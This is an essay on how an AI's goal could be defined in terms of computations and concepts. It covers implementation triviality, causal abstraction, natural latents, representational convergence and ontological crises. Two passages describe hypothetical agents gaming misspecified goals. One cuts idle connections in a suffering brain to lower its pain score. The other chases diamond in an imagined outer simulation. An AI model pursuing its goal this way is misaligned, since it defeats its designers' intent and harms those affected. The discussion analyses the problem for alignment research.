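Goals about computations would be useless if every object ran every program. Putnam argued in 1988 that something close to this is true. Chalmers sets out the argument in detail and then rejects it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

A finite-state automaton has a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's own example alternates between two states, but his recipe works for any number. Take an automaton with three, which goes from $A$ to $B$, from $B$ to $C$, and from $C$ back to $A$. Now take a rock between 12:00 and 12:06. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let $s_1$ be the set of all the total states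 it passes through in the first minute, $s_2$ the set for the second minute, and so on up to $s_6$. Then define three new physical states:

$$a = s_1 \lor s_4, \qquad b = s_2 \lor s_5, \qquad c = s_3 \lor s_6$$

During those six minutes, the rock goes through $a, b, c, a, b, c$. If we map $a$ to $A$, $b$ to $B$ and $c$ to $C$, the rock follows the automaton's rule exactly. If we group the rock's states differently, the same rock follows a different automaton. Putnam concluded that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton.

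If being in pain means implementing the right automaton, then the rock is in pain. An agent with the goal of minimising the number of things that implement that automaton would have nothing to do, since it could not change its score by calming an animal or crushing a rock. The Ramsey sentence for pain has the same weakness if $x$ and $y$ can be arbitrary collections of microstates.

Chalmers objects that the rock only happened to follow the rule. Implementation requires that for every transition $P \to Q$ in the automaton, if the system *were* in any physical state that maps to $P$, this would cause it to move to one that maps to $Q$. If the sun had come out at 12:01, the rock might have left $s_1$ for a state that isn't on the list. Some philosophers object instead that $a$, $b$ and $c$ are unnatural states. Chalmers doesn't use this reply, because he sees no objective line between natural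 and unnatural states that could support it.

The automaton's rule may also cover states that never come up. Suppose the automaton has a fourth state, $D$, which leads to $A$. The rock never entered a state that maps to $D$, and Putnam's recipe doesn't specify what the rock would have done if it had. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) makes the same point about arithmetic. We can map the atoms in a rock, or the changing shadow of a falling leaf, to the steps of working out that 3 × 3 is 9. But a system implements multiplication only if it would also have given the right answer for other numbers.

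### How much the reply rules out

Chalmers then shows that an object needs only a clock and a dial to meet these requirements. A clock is a part that reliably goes through a long series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. We map the clock's successive states to $A, B, C, A$ and so on when the dial is at 1, and to $D, A, B, C$ and so on when it is at 2. If someone had set the dial to 2, the object would have started in $D$ and moved reliably to $A$. Every object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton of this simple kind.

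According to Chalmers, this only shows that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. Suppose our three-state automaton moves to its next state when it receives a 1 and stays where it is when it receives a 0. A clock moves on in either case, so it doesn't implement this automaton. But an object that records every input does implement it, as long as it also gives the right outputs. Such an object never reaches the same physical state by two different series of inputs, so we can label each of its states with whatever state the automaton would be in after the same inputs.

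This has the strange result that a machine can implement a program that checks for primes without ever doing any work on primes. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another checks whether the number is prime and then prints 0 anyway. If we give the first machine a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the second.

Chalmers therefore describes minds with combinatorial automata, whose states have many parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the system must make the right transition from every combination of the parts' states. To imitate this with records of the past, each region would have to store the previous state of all the others. With three parts, the records would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they would be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as long. For anything as complex as a brain, the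 records would outgrow the known universe in a fraction of a second.

Chalmers finds it troubling that such a system would count as an implementation even in principle. This matters less for an agent with a goal, because the agent could never build one. His requirement that the parts of a computation occupy separate physical regions is more of a problem in practice, because ordinary computers move data around their memory and a part may have no fixed place. But dropping the requirement entirely would make combinatorial automata as easy to fake as simple ones. Chalmers leaves open how far the requirement can be loosened.

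Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies with a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open system goes through the same series of states as an automaton running a particular program on a particular input. This weaker claim is still a problem if what a creature feels during that time depends only on what happens in it, and not on what would have happened otherwise. Chalmers himself mentions a related puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Suppose someone blocks a connection that a system is not currently using. This seems unlikely to change what the system experiences, but it changes which transitions would have followed if things had gone differently, and so it can change which automaton the system implements.

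An agent told to reduce pain computations could predict which connections in a suffering brain will stay idle for the next hour and cut only those. The brain would go through the same states it would have gone through without the cuts, but it would no longer implement the pain automaton, so the agent's score would improve.

The bridge transform also depends on how the physical world would differ if a program's output were different. A rock doesn't count as running a pain program unless the agent's hypothesis requires a link between the rock and the program's output. This blocks Putnam's recipe, but the answer can be wrong if the hypothesis is wrong.

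### Any algorithm in any network

Researchers who study neural networks face the same problem when they try to find out which algorithm a network uses. One way to find out is to interfere with the network. Suppose an algorithm has an intermediate step that checks whether two parts of its input are equal. The researchers run the network on one input, copy the internal activity that they think stores the result of this check, and paste it into a run on another input. If the network's answer changes just as the algorithm's would under the same swap, this is evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Researchers call this relation between an algorithm and a network causal abstraction.

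The result depends on an alignment map, which rearranges the activity in each layer so that different parts of it correspond to different steps of the algorithm. Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be anything, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. They assume that:

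- the possible inputs are countable;
- no layer loses any information about the input;
- every layer can produce every output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The assumption that no layer loses information resembles Chalmers's record of inputs. In both cases the system reaches a different internal state for every input, so we can label those states however we like. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also connects the two debates, and examines whether triviality arguments still succeed when causal requirements are imposed.

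Sutter and colleagues then trained alignment maps to see whether the problem arises in practice. In one task, a language model reads a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, and has to name the recipient. The models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. With a powerful enough non-linear map, the researchers could perfectly match an algorithm for the task to models of every size before training, when their parameters were random. In a smaller network with random parameters, they reached over 80% accuracy on a task about whether pairs of inputs were equal.

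A network with random parameters has not learned to identify who received a mango, so the map must account for most of the match. Linear maps gave a more sensible result, coming close to a perfect match only after the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained.

The proof shows only that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as a form of extreme overfitting, with no guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Their trained maps also failed to match one of the algorithms they tried, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough.

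These results favour the objection that Chalmers declined to use. Causal tests don't seem to be enough unless we also limit how complicated the map from physical states to computational states can be. But some networks may store information in non-linear ways, so a strict limit would exclude computations they do perform. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set this limit. Programmers could make the goal well defined by writing in a limit of their choice, but if they chose badly, the agent would attribute pain to random networks or miss it in real brains.

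### Does computation need an observer?

Several papers from 2026 discuss whether physical systems compute anything by themselves. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) gives the example of an electronic gate whose output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. What the gate computes depends on whether we read a high voltage as 1 or as 0:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If low means 1 |
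|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND on the first reading and OR on the second. *From Maps to Metabolism* concludes that the function a system computes always depends on an observer's choice of mapping. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), from Google DeepMind, similarly argues that computation is a "mapmaker-dependent description" and needs a thinking agent to divide continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states. If this is right, a goal about computations has no definite meaning in physical terms until someone specifies the mapping.

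Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that labels such as 0 and 1 depend on an observer, but argue that the causal organisation under the labels does not. Once an engineer has decided which voltages count as high, the device determines whether a high voltage opens the next gate. They compare this to a triangle on a graph, whose angles stay the same when we swap the axes.

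They propose two requirements for any computational property that might matter to consciousness. It must stay the same when we relabel the system's variables, and it must show up in how the system responds to interventions. The first requirement means that AND and OR are not different properties of a logic gate, because swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns one into the other. A goal that met these requirements could not distinguish a brain simulation from a copy with every 0 and 1 swapped. That seems right, since the swap would not change how the parts affect each other.

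Ma and Kanai admit that scientists still have to decide which variables to use and where a system ends. They reply that experiments constrain these decisions, because a bad choice of variables predicts dependencies that don't appear when someone disturbs the system. The system's own dynamics should then determine the right level of detail. One proposal is to choose the level at which interventions are most informative about what the system will do next. Their reply works better against the rock example than against the random networks, where a contrived choice of variables did predict the effects of interventions.

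### Choosing the program

Even with a perfect account of implementation, the programmers would have to say which program is pain. Ma and Kanai's requirements only exclude properties that depend on an observer, so they don't determine which program to choose. Matching a creature's behaviour isn't enough either, because a giant table that lists a response to every possible input can behave just like a brain without working like one.

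The level of detail causes the same problem here as it did when Bechtel and Mundale compared brains. A human and an octopus may run the same program in outline, but almost certainly not in detail. If the programmers describe human pain neuron by neuron, no octopus will match the description, and they will again need a separate entry for each species. If they describe it as loosely as Putnam did, a short piece of software might count as being in pain.

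## The case that some kinds are patterns any good model will contain

The programmers would have fewer choices to make if some descriptions of the world were better than others regardless of what anyone wanted to use them for. An AI that modelled the world well might then already have the categories people care about, and the programmers could write its goal in terms of those categories.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) proposes a test for whether a pattern is real. Suppose someone wants to send a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Sending the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. The picture contains a real pattern if some exact description of it is shorter than that, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

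Dennett's pictures show vertical black bars with some of the dots in the wrong colour. Someone can reproduce such a picture from a description of the bars and a list of the wrong dots. An efficient list takes about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong and about 730 if 25% are wrong. If half are wrong, the list takes 900 bits, the same as recording every dot separately, so describing the bars saves nothing. The picture then no longer contains the pattern, even though the program that drew it started with bars.

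Dennett was defending the reality of beliefs. If we assume that someone sees a brick flying at them and doesn't want to be hit, we can predict that they will duck. Tracing the photons and neurotransmitters would give the same answer, but nobody could do the calculation.

### Gliders

The Game of Life is a simpler case, because its whole physics is one rule. Each cell on the grid has eight neighbours. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next step. Otherwise it is off.

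In Conway's Game of Life, cells don't move; they only switch on and off. But a glider, a group of five live cells, reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. On an otherwise empty grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, listing every cell takes 1,048,576 bits. Once we have described a glider's shape, we need only 20 bits for its position and 4 for its direction and stage of movement. We can also predict where it will be in 400 steps without applying the rule to any cells.

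Such predictions can fail, since stray live cells can break a glider. They are still useful for much larger objects. Engineers could in principle build a universal computer of about $10^{13}$ cells out of gliders and similar parts. If the computer were playing chess, someone who knew this could predict its next output by looking for a good move.

A goal of having many gliders is easy to state in terms of cells, because $f$ searches the grid for sixteen small arrangements. So at least one higher-level kind has both a short physical definition and a role in any efficient description of its world.

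However, Dennett's test allows many patterns in the same data. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts frequent errors. Brown uses a more complicated pattern that is wrong only 5% of the time, but he takes longer to work out each bet. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to call one right and the other wrong. Two agents could therefore model the world successfully and still not share the category that a goal needs.

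### Clusters held together by a mechanism

In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, Boyd (1991) narrows the choice of categories by asking which ones support reliable predictions. John Locke held that people make kinds by deciding which features to group under a name. Boyd points out that if the grouping were arbitrary, any substance might turn out like Kim's jade, and we could learn nothing about the next sample from the ones we had seen. Chemists do predict successfully from samples, so some groupings must match causes in the world.

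A kind can be such a pattern without having a strict definition. On the property-cluster view, its members share most of a set of properties, and some mechanism makes those properties occur together. *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (De Canson, 2026) applies this view to medicine. The process by which a disease affects the body explains why its symptoms, biological signs, prognosis and response to treatment tend to go together. A patient can have measles without having every typical symptom.

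Ian Hacking objected that people, not nature, decide which things belong to a family. He also thought social categories differ from natural ones because people change their behaviour in response to how others classify them. Boyd replied that we have to discover the definition of any category, even a social one, that is important for prediction or explanation. Causal relations, not convention, determine which properties belong in the cluster. Money could therefore be a property-cluster kind even though no single physical description covers all of it.

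But people may still have to decide how finely to divide the mechanisms. Craver, in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that this always involves some convention. Whether human and octopus pain are one kind or two would then depend partly on that convention, and so would what a goal of reducing pain covers.

### What Alice can know about Bob's model

Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can be sure that its concept also appears in another agent's model, whatever else that model contains. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make exactly the same predictions about some data but may explain the data differently. The data come in two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as measurements from two places. Alice explains the data with a latent variable $\Lambda^A$, and Bob with his own, $\Lambda^B$.

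Each latent has to account for everything that connects the two parts:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

This condition is called mediation. For example, the early rolls of a die that may be loaded help us predict later rolls, but only until we know exactly how the die is loaded.

The second condition, redundancy, says that we can work out the latent from either part alone:

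$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

In a photograph of a bicycle's frame, the bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches, because any one patch is enough to determine it. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let $\Lambda$ be a mediator and $\Lambda'$ a redundant variable. Once we know $\Lambda$, the two parts are independent, so learning $f_1(X_1)$ gives us no information about $f_2(X_2)$. But both equal $\Lambda'$, so each determines the other. Both statements can hold only if $\Lambda'$ has just one possible value given $\Lambda$, which means $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$.

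Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately. We can measure the errors with entropy, written $H$, which is uncertainty in bits:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \;\le\; I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$$

The first term on the right is the information the two parts still carry about each other once we know $\Lambda$. Each of the other two is our uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ after seeing only one of the parts. If all three are small, the mediator $\Lambda$ almost determines the redundant variable $\Lambda'$.

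The theorem guarantees that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, because a natural latent is redundant and Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption. She doesn't need to know anything else about how his model works.

No condition weaker than naturality would guarantee that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, which would be clumsy but would satisfy mediation, since nothing is left to learn about $X_1$ once we know it. For Alice's latent to be a function of his, she must be able to compute it from $X_1$ alone. Bob could equally have used $X_2$, so she must also be able to compute it from $X_2$ alone. Together these two requirements are redundancy, and Alice's latent already satisfies mediation, so it must be natural.

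Two natural latents over the same parts therefore also determine each other. A natural latent contains the least information that can explain the connection between the parts, and the most that we can read from each part separately. For this reason, Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of mind to use natural latents where they exist. A system that can store or transmit little information would tend to keep the smallest adequate summary, and one that can't rely on every input would tend to track information found in several inputs. Wentworth and Lorell don't prove either tendency.

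### A gas and a coin

Temperature comes close to satisfying both conditions. Suppose we take a cubic millimetre of air from each side of a room at equilibrium. Each sample contains about $2.5 \times 10^{16}$ molecules, enough to fix the temperature to within about 1.5 millionths of a kelvin. Temperature is therefore redundant, because we can get almost the same value from either sample. It also mediates between the samples. Collisions scramble the details of molecular motion, so once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one sample by studying those in the other.

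Bob might have no word for temperature, but if his model recorded the position and velocity of every molecule in one of the samples, he could still calculate the temperature that Alice uses as her latent. Alice would lose the guarantee that Bob can calculate her latent if it also included the direction in which some particular molecule was moving. The expanded latent would still be a mediator, but the far side of the room contains no information about that molecule, and Bob's model might not either.

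Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a simpler case. Carol has a coin with an unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias is an exact mediator, because the two batches are independent once Carol knows it. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, since the second batch usually has the same median unless the coin is almost fair. Carol can estimate the bias to within roughly 0.03 from a thousand flips, so she would be unsure of the median only if the bias were within about 0.03 of one half. The chance of that is about 6%, and in those cases she has up to one bit of uncertainty. This gives a rough estimate of 0.06 bits, close to the exact figure of 0.058.

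The general form of the theorem allows an error of this size for each batch, so the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Here the first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the error terms is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits.

The median is not a natural latent. Suppose Carol knows only that the first batch's median is heads, meaning heads came up more often than tails. If she then learns that the batch had 950 heads, she should expect far more heads in the second batch than if she learns it had 510. The coin's bias comes closer to being a natural latent, but no batch reveals it exactly. If Carol rounds the bias coarsely, the two batches will more often give the same rounded value, but that value will leave out more of the information they share.

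### Where no natural latent exists

Two parts have an exact natural latent only if we can compute the same quantity from either part alone, and the parts are independent once we know its value. Many connections in the world don't meet these conditions. Suppose two towns each have rain on half of all days, and their weather matches on 80% of days. We can't learn anything about one town's weather with certainty from the other's, so they have no exact natural latent.

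We could try to find an approximate latent. If we use the first town's weather, mediation holds exactly, but seeing only the second town's weather leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the first's, out of a possible 1. We could also use a constant, which is perfectly redundant and has a mediation error of only 0.28 bits, but contains no information about the weather. A small error is therefore not enough to show that a concept is useful.

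Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the data. If Alice divides photographs into left and right halves while Bob divides them into broad shading and fine detail, the theorem does not establish how her latents relate to his. They may have many other divisions to try, but at least one must suit both models for the theorem to apply.

The assumption of equal predictions is hard to satisfy when one agent is a person and the other is a much more capable AI, but they need to agree only about $X_1$ and $X_2$. Both could predict the temperature readings in a room equally well, even if only the AI could predict next month's weather. For a kind such as pain, an AI might predict a patient's behaviour better than the patient's doctor does, and the guarantee would then not apply to that behaviour.

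Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. Someone still has to find it and work out which natural latent, if any, a person's word refers to.

### Dogs, chairs and honesty

*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, argues that work on natural latents keeps using the same few examples, mainly gases, dogs and trees. This work rarely considers friendship, loyalty or goodness, although values like these are one reason for wanting the theory. The post proposes testing the mathematics on a list that includes balls in general and a particular ball called Bluey, oranges, a gas, dogs in general and a dog called Fido, monogamy, and consciousness.

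Whether the natural latent is closer to "Fido" or to "dog" depends on the data we choose. Two tissue samples from Fido contain almost the same genome, so we can learn from either that he is a dog. But both samples also carry signs of his age, his breed and perhaps an illness. Knowing only that he is a dog doesn't explain why the samples share these signs, so the natural latent is closer to "Fido". To get the general concept, we could let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two large groups of dogs. We could learn nearly the same things about canine anatomy and behaviour from either group, and once we knew them, we could learn little more about one group by studying the other.

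A commenter on the post doubts that "chair" is natural in this sense. Rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats vary widely in physical form, and what they have in common is that one person can sit on them. Two groups of chairs might have similar statistics about legs and backs, but those statistics would describe common designs, and we might not be able to use them to decide whether a new object, such as a beanbag, was a chair.

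"Chair" looks more promising if the data include people. Suppose we watch an object in an office on Monday and Tuesday. We could learn from either day alone that people sit on it, and that fact explains much of what the two days have in common. An agent that predicts how people behave might therefore need something like our concept, while one that models only the furniture might not. On Boyd's view, "chair" could still be a kind, because human bodies and furniture makers keep its typical properties together.

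Other commenters on *A Test Suite for Concepts* discuss honesty. A person who sets an ant trap deceives the ants, but we wouldn't normally call this dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ants as creatures we communicate with. One commenter worries that a superintelligent AI might see people the same way. Another notes that words like "honesty" and "pest" include a judgment about whether something is good or bad, so two agents could make the same predictions about a beetle and disagree about whether it was a pest.

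### Pain across different realizers

A kind can be a natural latent even if it has several physical realizers. If a gas and radiation share a box at equilibrium, we could work out the temperature from either one. Once we know it, we could learn almost nothing more about the radiation from the molecules, or vice versa. The temperature is then a natural latent over two physically very different things.

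A gas and radiation can exchange energy until their temperatures match, so we can then find the temperature of one by measuring the other. Nothing makes an octopus's pain match a person's, so we can't work out how much one is suffering by examining the other. A natural latent might still exist within one creature. An injury affects a person's nerves, hormones and behaviour, and each of these carries some information about how badly they are hurt. But each also varies for other reasons, as when someone hides an injury, so the latent would be approximate.

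A natural latent over what many humans and many octopuses have in common would include both the functional role and the nerve cells, because a natural latent contains everything that we can read off from each part separately. The agents could share this latent perfectly and still not know whether to count a robot that has the functional role but no nerve cells.

### Do separately trained networks agree?

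The theorem doesn't establish which concepts an AI will learn. In *The Pragmascope Idea*, Wentworth splits the more ambitious claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis, into three parts. The first is that distant parts of the world affect each other mostly through small summaries, the second is that many kinds of mind come to use some of those summaries, and the third is that the summaries match concepts people recognise. He hoped to build an instrument that would list the concepts in a trained network as reliably as a thermometer measures temperature.

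His own early tests gave mixed results. He learned little from an experiment on a network that classified handwritten digits, because a few misclassified images dominated the outcome. A test on image generators went better. When two generators produced nearly the same image, the ways it could easily vary were roughly the same in both. He described this as rough testing that didn't follow carefully from the theory.

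*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that networks converge. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, and inputs with similar lists are neighbours. Huh and colleagues took captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both sets. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more similar to one another.

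Huh and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They suggested that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) extended the comparison to 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Their inputs ranged from text codes to the positions of atoms, and their representations were also significantly aligned.

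Some of the apparent convergence was a statistical artefact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that networks can look more alike by chance when they represent each input with a longer list of numbers. Researchers who report the best match between any two layers also have more chances to find a high score when the networks are deeper. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs of pictures and captions and measured how much similarity remained.

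With this correction, across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of the overall layout of the representations. It stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by the overlap between neighbours. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs were.

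In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues argued that this comparison mixed two differences, one between local and global structure and one between connections and distances. For each model, they joined all the inputs with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and then checked which links two models shared. After a similar correction, this overlap also tended to rise with model capacity, but it weakened when they required the distances to match as well. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) then found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so most of the global result repeated the local one. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance, but showed no established trend with size.

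A larger problem is that Huh and colleagues had used only 1,024 pictures. With so few, a picture of a car may have no close neighbours, and two models can match it to the same poor one. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the same test pictures but increased the number of possible neighbours to as many as 15 million. Between picture models and text models, the overlap in the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that both used pictures, or both used text, still had an overlap of between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

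In an illustration from Koepke and colleagues, the vision model finds another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same car model. The overlap held steady when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, so the models' broad categories did match. Longer captions improved the match only up to a few hundred words. They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the trend in which models that reasoned better matched vision models more closely.

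These results are roughly what the theory of natural latents predicts. We can treat a picture and its caption as $X_1$ and $X_2$. Both show that there is a car, but usually only the picture shows its exact pose, so "car" is a candidate for a natural latent and the pose isn't. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI to have the concept of a car or a dog, but less useful for a goal about pain, where much depends on unusual cases such as octopuses and robots.

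The models' agreement may also come more from people than from the world. Koepke and colleagues point out that models trained on overlapping internet data should share broad categories. People took the pictures and wrote the captions in that data, so the models may have learned human categories from them. Those categories would still help programmers whose AI had learned from such data. The scientific models are better evidence that the categories come from the world, though people also chose which molecules and proteins to include.

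*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers haven't agreed on what the representations are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that such similarity measures can't determine what a representation is about. Suppose two networks respond in the same way to every dog, and also to foxes seen at dusk. Their shared representation could mean "dog", with occasional mistakes, or "dog or fox at dusk", with none. A similarity measure would show a perfect match in either case.

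## Whether the goal survives a change of physical theory

An AI that replaces its theory of physics has a similar problem matching its new concepts to its old ones. Its programmers wrote its goal in the terms of the old theory, and the new theory may lack those terms. De Blanc describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum theory, its new model may contain no atoms, leaving it no way to evaluate its goal.

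### An agent that can believe only in atoms

Yudkowsky worked through an extreme case on Arbital using AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its sense data and favours short ones that predict well. It can maximise a reward signal, but nobody knows how to make it maximise diamond, because a program that predicts a webcam's output needn't represent carbon atoms anywhere a programmer could find them. One such program might simulate a universe in which a superintelligent civilization arises and predicts the webcam's output. A utility function could then measure the amount of diamond only by locating the civilization and decoding its thoughts, and only if the civilization had worked out the answer.

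Yudkowsky therefore imagined programmers in about 1900 who know about atoms but not nuclei. They allow the agent only hypotheses that they can read, and every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms. A carbon atom appears as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it bonds to, so the utility function can count the type-6 objects bound to exactly four others. The agent has unlimited computing power and a fixed rule for turning simulated light into webcam data. Its classical physics fits everything the programmers have observed so far.

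Then the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses describes a quantum universe directly, but enough classical atoms can form a computer that simulates quantum physics. The simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer of this kind is simulating a quantum universe and sending the results to the webcam. What we call diamonds would then be only data in the simulation, and real diamond could exist only outside it, so the agent tries to make diamond there. Yudkowsky doesn't predict what the agent would do, but it would have no reason to make the diamonds its programmers wanted.

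### Caring only about fundamental carbon

This agent behaves exactly like one that accepts quantum physics but cares only about diamond made of fundamental carbon, meaning carbon atoms with no smaller parts. Suppose the second agent assigns a utility of 0 to every universe without such atoms. Its expected utility for an action $a$ is

$$EU(a) = \sum_{w\ \text{atomic}} P(w)\,U(w,a) \;+ \sum_{w\ \text{quantum}} P(w)\cdot 0$$

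The second sum is zero whatever the agent does, so only the atomic universes affect its choice. The first agent considers only those universes. Its probabilities are larger because they have to add up to 1 without the quantum universes, but this doesn't change which action scores highest.

Suppose the second agent is 99.9999% sure of quantum physics and assigns the remaining one-in-a-million probability to the giant computer. One plan would create $10^{40}$ atoms' worth of diamond if quantum physics is true and nothing otherwise. Another would create one atom's worth, and only if the giant computer exists. The first plan scores 0 and the second scores 0.000001, so the agent chooses the second.

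The programmers therefore have to let the agent believe in quantum physics and also change its utility function, so that "carbon atom" now means a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and "bound" means sharing electrons. Arbital calls this change to the utility function utility rebinding.

People usually rebind their values without noticing. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default rule: if X turns out to consist of Y, we should value Y as we valued X. Under this rule, someone who valued warmth for its own sake would still value it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could instead conclude that warmth doesn't exist and stop caring about it. Both responses are consistent, so consistency is no reason to prefer one over the other. The article appeals to people's unsettled intuitions, on the grounds that it isn't very sensible to end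 up valuing nothing. But an agent with a fixed utility function has no unsettled intuitions to appeal to, so if its function counts only fundamental carbon, it has no reason of its own to change that.

### De Blanc's translation method

Yudkowsky wrote that there were no candidate formulas for rebinding, although de Blanc had already published one for very small worlds. De Blanc's agents use finite-state models. At each step, the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new.

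The map $\phi$ takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. De Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it may not be an exact inverse. He wants each model to be able to make the other's predictions. To predict an action's result in the new model, we can translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's direct prediction.

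De Blanc measures the remaining error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a true distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This is zero if the two match and infinite if $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The best pair of maps makes this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

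(The formula in the paper has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which gives matrices of the wrong size. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

In an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader complained that de Blanc never explains why he uses this divergence, which changes when $p$ and $q$ are swapped. The total stays the same when the two models are swapped, though, because the two halves of the formula just switch places. Another reader thought it was too early to look for an algorithm while so many philosophical questions about changing ontologies were open.

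### The corridor

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four places have utilities $(0, 0, 0, 1)$. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc thought the agent should still go to the right end, or just possibly stop one step short because the corridor is longer than it expected.

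His program started with random maps, improved them in small steps, and found several local optima. In the best map from ten runs, the two new places on the left match the two old ones on the left, and likewise on the right. The new middle place matches the second old place with probability 0.503 and the third with probability 0.496. Composing the old utilities with this map gives $(0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end.

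The sensors made this goal easy to translate. If $\phi$ had matched the new right end to one of the old middle places, the old model would have predicted "neither end" where the agent sees "right end", and the total error would have been infinite.

The method works less well in the middle of the corridor. An agent that steps right from the new middle place always reaches the fourth place, but a prediction made through the old model gives that result a probability of only 0.36 and gives the right end 0.50. De Blanc says that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. That is roughly true for the four old places, but the new middle place returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28.

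A goal about something the agent never sees could fail completely. Suppose a sealed room contains a lamp that is either red or green, and a switch outside changes its colour. De Blanc requires the map between the old and new models to depend only on their structure, not on how their states are labelled. Matching red to red then scores as well as matching red to green, so an agent that wanted the lamp to be red might end up wanting it to be green.

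De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing power for large models. It doesn't cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or an agent whose sensors or motors are replaced. He points out that people go through such crises too, and recommends finding out how they reinterpret their values.

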